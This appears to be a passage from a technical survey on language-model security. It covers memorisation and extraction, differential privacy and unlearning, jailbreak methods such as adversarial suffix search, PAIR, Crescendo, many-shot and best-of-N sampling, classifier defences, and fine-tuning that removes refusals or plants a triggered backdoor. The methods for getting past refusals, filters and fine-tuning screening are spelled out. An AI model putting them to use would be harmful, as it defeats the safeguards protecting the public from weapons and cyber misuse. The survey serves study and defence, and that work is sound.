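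Liu and colleagues also report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, but that figure is doubtful. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that it counts runs of as few as five matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper also objects that the summaries may give away some of the wording, and criticises the lack of control experiments. Liu and colleagues do describe two controls, which compare the test books with unrelated books and with the text generated for them. But neither control gives the model a summary of a book it cannot have trained on, which would show how much of the wording the summaries give away.

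The paper's breakdown supports much of the objection. When the models were trained on one author and tested on others, matches covered 48.5% of the average book, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in runs of more than 50 words. Multiplying the two percentages gives less than 3% of a book. Some books are clear exceptions. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in such long runs.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that short matches can be misleading evidence of memorisation. They gave the OLMo 2 32B model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages written later, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were predictable text rather than memorised text. They propose using such comparisons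 to set the probability above which a passage counts as memorised. For books, this threshold can be as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage, and nobody could extract a passage just above it by sampling.

### What predicts memorisation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more training data when they are larger, when the text appears more often in the data and when the attacker supplies a longer piece of the original. Each relationship is roughly log-linear, so every tenfold increase adds about the same amount. The effect of repetition helps to explain why models memorise famous books, which people quote and copy all over the web. Model size is a less reliable guide for a single work. Pythia 12B, for example, had memorised slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

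Longer training on the same data also increases the risk, and texts seen late in training are easier to identify as members than those seen earlier. However, membership inference and extraction do not always expose the same texts. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 members that LiRA had correctly identified. The easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Training on a text can slightly raise the probability a model gives it without making the model likely to output it.

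### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. Let M be a training algorithm that uses randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P( M(D) ∈ S ) ≤ exp(ε_DP) · P( M(D′) ∈ S ) + δ.

The privacy budget ε_DP limits how much more likely any outcome becomes when a given record is included, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

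The definition limits every membership inference attack. Let S be the set of models for which an attacker would guess "member". If D contains the record and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the true-positive rate (TPR) and the one on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR), so

TPR ≤ exp(ε_DP) · FPR + δ.

With ε_DP = 2, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most 7.39 × 0.1%, or about 0.74%. This holds even if the attacker has the weights and unlimited computing power. LiRA's 8.4% against the undefended CIFAR-10 model is more than eleven times that limit. By the same formula, if δ is 0, training that leaks this much cannot have an ε_DP below ln(84), or about 4.4. Researchers use attacks in this way to check whether a supposedly private training program works as intended.

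The standard training algorithm, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, changes how each step uses the gradients:

1. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
2. Clip it to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
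4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters as usual.

Clipping limits the influence of an unusual record, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Patterns that many examples share still add up across a batch, so large batches lose less accuracy. Every training step uses some of the privacy budget, and the developer keeps a running total of how much has been used.

Many developers apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning, which leaves the pretraining data unprotected. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy throughout. Google reports a guarantee of ε_DP ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored about 11%, compared with about 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a supplied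 passage, VaultGemma scored 62% and Gemma 3 scored 63%. The two models also differed in their training data and methods, so privacy does not account for the whole gap. Google said VaultGemma's overall usefulness was comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers one sequence at a time, so the model may still learn a person's address if it appears in hundreds of sequences. Differential privacy also does little against property inference, because a property of the whole dataset does not depend on any one record.

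### Removing duplicates and filtering outputs

Since repeated text is easier to extract, developers often remove duplicates before training. Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that this made models output memorised text about ten times less often. Nasr and colleagues found no such benefit in the Pythia models. The 6.9-billion-parameter version trained on deduplicated data copied 0.596% of its output from its training data, compared with 0.548% for the ordinary version. One likely reason is that Pythia's developers trained both versions on the same number of tokens, so training repeated the smaller, deduplicated dataset more times. Removing duplicates also does not protect text that a model memorises from a single document. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that combining different prompts, model sizes and training checkpoints could double the amount extracted,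 even from models trained on deduplicated data.

An output filter compares a model's answer with protected text and blocks matches. Small changes to the text can get past a filter that blocks only exact matches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which the probability of an exact copy was zero but the probability of a copy with at most five token edits was 0.86. Ahmed and colleagues got past some safeguards by asking for shorter pieces of text. A filter can also help with membership inference. If it blocks only text from the training data, an attacker can get the model to repeat a passage and see whether the filter blocks it, as Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

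### Does unlearning delete anything?

Unlearning tries to remove particular data from a model after training, for example because someone has asked a company to delete their records. Retraining without the data does this properly but is expensive. A developer who uses partition-and-vote needs to retrain only the model whose part contained the data. Approximate methods instead adjust the finished model, for instance by raising its loss on the unwanted text:

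θ ← θ + η ∇L.

Unlearning makes a model less likely to reproduce particular training text, but the information may remain in the weights. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits. These methods change each weight only slightly to avoid other damage, so rounding the new weight often gives the same value as rounding the original. The attack by Egashira and colleagues described earlier uses the same effect to hide harmful behaviour.

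Shengyuan Hu and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on a small amount of loosely related text could also make it output what it had supposedly unlearned. A company can block both attacks by keeping the weights private and controlling fine-tuning, but nobody can stop users of an open-weight model from trying them.

Deleting one person's data, even properly, can expose someone else. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) removed the training images most vulnerable to membership inference and retrained the model. Other images that had been safe then became vulnerable.

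## How do users get generative models to produce what they should refuse?

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so a jailbreak can still extract it. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests about a subject. Someone trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps, so a jailbreak that worked on only one request would be of little use to them.

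### Why refusal training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) traces jailbreaks to two causes. One is that developers train a model to predict text well, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. If a user adds that the answer must open with a cheerful agreement, the model tends to comply, because the instruction is harmless in itself and training penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has agreed, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation, because people who have just agreed to help rarely refuse in the next sentence. Forbidding the usual wording of a refusal has a similar effect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds another technique, which is to claim that the request has an educational or research purpose.

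The other cause is that refusal training covers far fewer kinds of input than pretraining. A model may have learned rare languages, simple ciphers and Base64, a standard code that writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. If nearly all of its refusal examples were in plain English, it may understand an encoded request and answer it because the request doesn't trigger its tendency to refuse. *Generalization Limits* reports evidence for this from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist individually.

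Many known attacks fit one cause or the other. Iyer and colleagues list 377 types of attack on safety training, of which 125 disguise the request and 108 rely on persuasion or deception.

### Searching for a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues turned the first cause into an optimisation problem in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The attacker adds a string of tokens s to a harmful request x and picks an opening t = (t₁, t₂, …) that agrees to help. The attack then looks for the suffix that makes this opening most probable:

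minimise −Σ ln p(tᵢ | x, s, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) over s.

This is the ordinary training loss, with the suffix as the unknown instead of the parameters. The attacker can only swap whole tokens, so projected gradient descent does not apply directly. The method, greedy coordinate gradient, works in rounds:

1. Use the gradient to estimate, for each position in the suffix, how much the loss would change with every other token in the vocabulary.
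2. Keep the most promising replacements for each position.
3. Make a few hundred copies of the suffix, each with one randomly chosen replacement from those lists, and compute the true loss for each.
4. Keep the best copy and start again.

The third step is necessary because the gradient is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one.

Computing the gradient requires the weights, but suffixes optimised against the total loss over many requests and several open-weight models also work on models the attacker can only query. In 2023 such suffixes got answers to 86.6% of test requests from GPT-3.5, 46.9% from GPT-4 and 2.1% from Claude 2, counting a request as answered if any of several suffixes worked. One likely reason for the difference is that Vicuna, an open-weight model used in the search, had been fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations. The developers of all three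 tested models have long since replaced them.

The suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a filter can flag text with a very high perplexity. AutoDAN, another automated search, evades such filters by looking for readable prompts.

### Persuasion, escalation and examples

An attacker can also have one language model write jailbreaks for another. In PAIR, which Chao and colleagues published in 2023, the attacking model rewrites a harmful request, a judge scores the target's answer, and the attacking model uses the score to try again. PAIR often succeeded within twenty queries, without access to the target's weights.

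In gradual escalation, the user spreads a harmful request over a conversation. They start with a general question that any model would answer, then refer to the model's own replies while asking for slightly more each time. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft automated this in 2024 and called it Crescendo. A filter that checks each message separately may find nothing to block, because no single message contains the harmful request.

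Many-shot prompting exploits long contexts. The user fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real one. The model continues the pattern. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2024 that the loss on the harmful answer fell roughly as a power law in the number of examples n:

−ln p(harmful answer) ≈ C · n^(−α).

Further fine-tuning against the attack raised C but hardly changed α. An attacker therefore needed more examples, but these could still fit in a long enough context.

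### Trying many times

A model's output is partly random, and small changes to a prompt can alter the answer. Hughes and colleagues used this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) by repeating a request with random changes to its spelling and capital letters until one version worked. With 10,000 attempts per request, GPT-4o answered 89% of the harmful requests at least once and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 78%. Ahmed and colleagues used the same method on newer models in 2025 to extract the books described earlier.

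If S(N) is the share of requests that the model answers at least once in N attempts, the results roughly follow

−ln S(N) ≈ a · N^(−b).

With a = 4 and b = 0.3, for example, one attempt succeeds on 1.8% of requests, 100 attempts on 37%, and 10,000 on 78%. If every request had the same 1.8% chance on each independent attempt, 100 attempts would succeed on 84%. The slower rise suggests that requests differ greatly in difficulty, with a long tail of very resistant ones.

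Developers who report that a model refuses 98% of attempts may make it sound safer than it is, because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success.

### Images and sound

Many language models also accept images and recordings. Pixels can be changed by small amounts, so an attacker who has the model's weights can use projected gradient descent to find an image that makes a harmful answer more probable. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that this worked on open models that had resisted the text attacks of the time. Iyer and colleagues counted 126 distinct attacks in the category for altered images.

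These images transfer less well than suffixes do. Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2024 that images computed for one or several open models rarely worked on others. An attacker without the weights can instead put the request into a picture as text. This exploits the second cause if the refusal examples were mostly text. Hughes and colleagues also extended repeated sampling to pictures, by varying the font, colour and position of the text, and to speech, by varying its speed, pitch and background noise.

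### Training the model to resist

Adversarial fine-tuning adds known jailbreaks to the training data, with refusals as the correct answers. It resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers, but the developer has no simple bound on what the attacker may write, so new kinds of prompt can fall outside the training data. A variant called latent adversarial training alters the model's internal activations during training instead of searching for adversarial prompts.

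OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, trains a reasoning model to work out which part of the safety policy applies before it answers. The developer generates examples of reasoning and answers with the policy in the context, then removes the policy and fine-tunes the model on the examples. During reinforcement learning, a second model, given the policy, scores the answers. This can help with disguised requests, since a model that decodes a cipher while reasoning can recognise that the decoded request is one it should refuse.

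Training still makes a large difference in frontier models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports better resistance in long interactions, where users escalate gradually. But about one request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI also relies on classifiers and offline detection.

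### Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier outside the model can block what the model fails to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic that begins with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemistry, the list might permit explanations of household chemicals and forbid advice on acquiring restricted ones. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers on both kinds of subject. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and fine-tune two classifiers on the results.

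The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. The answer can therefore appear on the user's screen as the model generates it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the participants' 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

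Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others scored points by getting very long answers. None of the successful attacks used many-shot prompting. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software fault had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so nobody could have deployed it. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers against chemical-weapons questions and tested them on a fixed set of jailbreaks:

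| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts blocked | 14% | 95% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computation to run the system | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

People spent thousands of hours attacking one system, but the low refusal rate was measured on another. Some of the attacks in the fixed set were designed to get past classifiers, but people who could adapt to the second system's replies might have found more.

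A public challenge followed in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with a guarded model in a week. Four teams got through all eight levels and shared $55,000. One of them used a universal jailbreak and another used a nearly universal one. The Decoder reported that the first success came within six days, after about 3,700 hours of combined effort. Participants used ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for suspicious words.

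### A cheaper and stronger version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this design. An attacker could scatter a request through a long harmless text, such as a computer program, and ask the model to put it back together. The attacker could also have the model answer in code words, which a classifier could not interpret if it checked the answer without the question.

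Disguising a request can make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions when they were asked plainly, but only 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. The difference between the two disguises suggests that a better one might preserve more of the model's ability.

The new system therefore checks each answer together with its question. To save computation, it first uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers the language model has already computed. At token t the probe calculates

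z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b,

where ψ(t) is the list of internal values and W and b are learned. For one model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

The probe is hard to train because each label covers a whole conversation. If two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one turns harmful, an ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues average z over 16 tokens to get z̄(t), then weight each token's loss in proportion to exp(z̄(t)/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens with a low z̄(t) then add little to the loss, so the probe can give the opening a low score without being penalised if the conversation later turns harmful.

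If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of Claude traffic, the larger classifier checked about 5.5% of exchanges. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, and the safeguards needed 3.5% as much computation as Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older pair of classifiers.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious flaw, meaning an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the eight test questions in enough detail. The earlier design had 13 such flaws in 695,000 attempts, a rate that would give between three and four in 198,000. Finding only one suggests an improvement, but the count is too small to be reliable. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate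 version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Watching the account

A classifier that checks each exchange separately lets an attacker keep trying. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2026, describes the first fully automated attack to find universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also worked against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The queries cost only a few hundred dollars, but the method took months to develop.

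The attack needed 660,000 queries against one system and 800,000 against the other. At least in the OpenAI test, the attack used accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many flagged prompts. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures, but the Institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because improving the classifier alone may not be enough.

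Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly match attackers who learn from repeated queries with defences such as limiting query rates and detecting unusual activity. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. An attacker could spread queries over many accounts, as distillers do, so this defence depends on how well a company can link those accounts.

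### What still works on 2026 models

The simplest attacks still work on some leading models. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, split public jailbreak techniques into building blocks and had a program recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of using this method to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 across all subjects and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. The program found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

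The Gemini figure may be too high, because human reviewers found that the automated grader had missed 21 of 85 harmful answers by that model, according to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The costs apply only to attacks by FAR.AI's own program. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak made GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that the program could not break, help with cyberattacks. Skilled people evidently find attacks that the program, which recombines known techniques, does not.

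Combinations of disguise, role-play and other publicly known tricks still break weakly defended models. Against the best-defended models, the known successes come from experts or from automated search guided by the system's responses. Many-shot prompts and gibberish suffixes work much less well when a classifier checks the output, because the output still contains the harmful answer. Repeated sampling remains useful wherever attackers can easily retry. The results above for images and sound all predate the current classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how well those attacks work now.

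In September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less severe ones. It also said the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2, released in November, kept strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, for work in those fields.

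### Minutes, hours and subjects

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The table combines results from the institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* and *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies of its red team.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
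| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful subjects and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the experts broke the older model with a public attack but had to invent one for the newer model. A novice would probably need far longer. But the Institute sometimes has advantages that a real attacker lacks. When it tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, the reasoning of the safety monitors, and models without some guardrails. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the Institute could test others separately.

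The Institute has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Its researchers took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including tasks for agents, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying the final version. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

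Both trends can continue together. Seven hours of expert work is little for a well-funded group, but it stops many people who would try a prompt copied from a forum. The Institute argues that this delay is valuable because it gives others time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Open-weight models don't provide the same delay, since users can retrain them to stop refusing. The impossibility proofs and the study of twelve broken defences, both discussed later, suggest that no filter will catch everything.

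Greater capability alone has not made models much harder to break. In a public competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks. A capable model can even be easier to exploit if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitor does not. The Institute attributes most of the progress to companies' work on particular defences.

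Companies have concentrated their defensive effort on a few subjects, above all biological weapons. A classifier trained on biology won't block a request for a fraudulent email. Harmful requests are also easier to distinguish from legitimate ones in some subjects than in others. Few people need detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous, but a company testing its own network may ask the same questions as an attacker. A stricter cybersecurity classifier therefore blocks more defenders as well as more attackers.

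When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, requests that its cyber classifiers flagged went to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's system card. Someone soon announced a jailbreak, but Anthropic said it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. AI Frontiers reports that within days the US government shut down access to the model over an alleged jailbreak limited to a narrow area of cybersecurity. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also published a list of what its cyber classifiers are meant to block and a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

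## What happens to safeguards when the attacker can change the weights?

A small amount of fine-tuning removes most of a language model's refusals and usually leaves its other abilities intact, so an attacker who can retrain a model does not need to find a jailbreak. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model on their own hardware. Some companies also fine-tune their closed models on data that customers upload, which gives an attacker a more limited way to change the weights.

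### Why refusal is easy to remove

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer in its training examples. Developers use examples of refusals to train a model to refuse, and an attacker can use the same method with compliant answers. Since refusal training leaves the knowledge from pretraining in place, the attacker only has to change how the model responds. In 2023, Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model keeps.

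Measurements inside models support this explanation. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that one direction in these activations largely controls refusal. Suppressing it made chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Later work complicates the claim that refusal has a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, although steering a model with any of them has much the same effect. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. A model's activations can therefore still mark a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal.

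### Ten examples are enough

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial service and Llama 2 7B on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4, as judge, gave the highest harmfulness score.

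| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none harmful | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

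The starting rates differ because the system prompts differed. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and Llama 2 needed only five training steps.

Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget some of its refusal training when it is fine-tuned on them, or that training for helpfulness works against refusal. The bank in the earlier example could therefore have weakened its agent's refusals by accident when it fine-tuned the model on old correspondence.

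### Newer open-weight models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways and searched for the best settings for each pairing of model and attack. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on how fully and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74.

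The 21 models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and newer ones have since replaced many of them. Hossain and colleagues also tested two larger models, and the attacks worked on those too. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 and Qwen3 32B reached 0.88. The limit on lost ability matters because heavy fine-tuning can badly damage a model. Without the limit, one attack cut Qwen3 8B's knowledge score from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may comply with every request but give little useful help.

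Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tested it by using reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### Checks on commercial fine-tuning

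A company that fine-tunes a closed model for customers can inspect both the customers' data and the finished model. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out that the company usually does not repeat the expensive refusal training afterwards, so it relies on the model still refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), the usual safeguard is a classifier that checks the uploaded examples and rejects datasets with too much harmful content.

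In 2023, OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. A much better filter was possible, since GPT-4 flagged all 100 when they used it as a judge, but even GPT-4 flagged none of the ten obedience examples. Screening also does not stop ordinary data from accidentally weakening the safeguards.

OpenAI has since become stricter. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that the company rejects a whole fine-tuning job if its filter flags one example, and audits the model after training. The filter blocked the researchers' early attempts, which disguised the harmful content. Hossain and colleagues describe other ways around screening, such as mixing a few harmful examples into harmless data.

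The company can also add its own examples of refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to 100 harmful examples, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that were harmful fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 refusals to the Alpaca dataset lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%.

Testing the finished model catches crude attacks, but a customer can plant a backdoor that hides the change. One of Qi and colleagues' models gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the test instructions, and to 63.3% when the instructions included a trigger. A company that runs the model itself can still check the model's answers with classifiers and close the customer's account. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it.

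### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers of open-weight models therefore try to build the defence into the weights. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. If A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack A, the developer trains the model to

minimise the average over A of L_harm(A(θ)) + λ · L_keep(θ).

L_harm is high when the attacked model is more likely to give harmful answers than refusals, L_keep is high when the original model has lost ordinary abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. This is adversarial training with attacks on the weights instead of the input.

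SEAM, another method, tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. It includes a term that minimises

cos( ∇L(harmful answers), ∇L(harmless answers) ).

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, every step that makes harmful answers more likely also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

Such defences often fail when the attacker varies the retraining. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that TAR's developers had released. Its highest harmfulness score was 0.12 below that of the undefended model, but before any attack it scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

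Some defences worked against a weaker attacker. With at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, the Booster defence lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Full-strength fine-tuning still raised the score of every model with this defence to at least 0.82. Booster might be useful to a commercial service that limits what customers can do, but users of an open-weight model face no such limits. Hossain and colleagues also note that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

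An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, suppressed the refusal direction in versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained with SEAM and TAR. On one set of harmful requests, the share answered rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. They counted a request as answered if any of 96 altered copies of the model answered it, so a single copy would answer fewer. TAR clearly helped, but the harmful knowledge was still in both models.

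### Leaving the knowledge out

An attacker has to teach a model anything it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To filter the training data, a program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version of the filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, which was between 8% and 10% of documents. A milder version used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

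O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on biology questions that serve as a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance, yet they showed no noticeable loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, reading or common sense.

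The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The models withstood over ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier defences applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those earlier defences but did not affect the filtered models.

The filtered models could still use facts supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract containing the answer. An agent with a search tool could find such texts itself, though so could its user. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented much of this use of supplied facts, but no model withstood supplied facts and retraining together.

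300 million tokens is only about 0.055% of what the models trained on, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the stand-in dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were far weaker than leading ones, and a better attack might recover more.

Filtering training data seems to work best for knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. It has not reliably prevented toxic language, probably because producing such language doesn't require rare knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can help with hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

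Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that reduction. Halving the data still leaves a lot to learn from, so this is weak evidence against stricter filters.

### Filtering in 2026

A filter that removes whole documents also removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the target material, but only 44% of what it flagged was target material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Its largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.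 When whole documents were removed, the matching unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computation.

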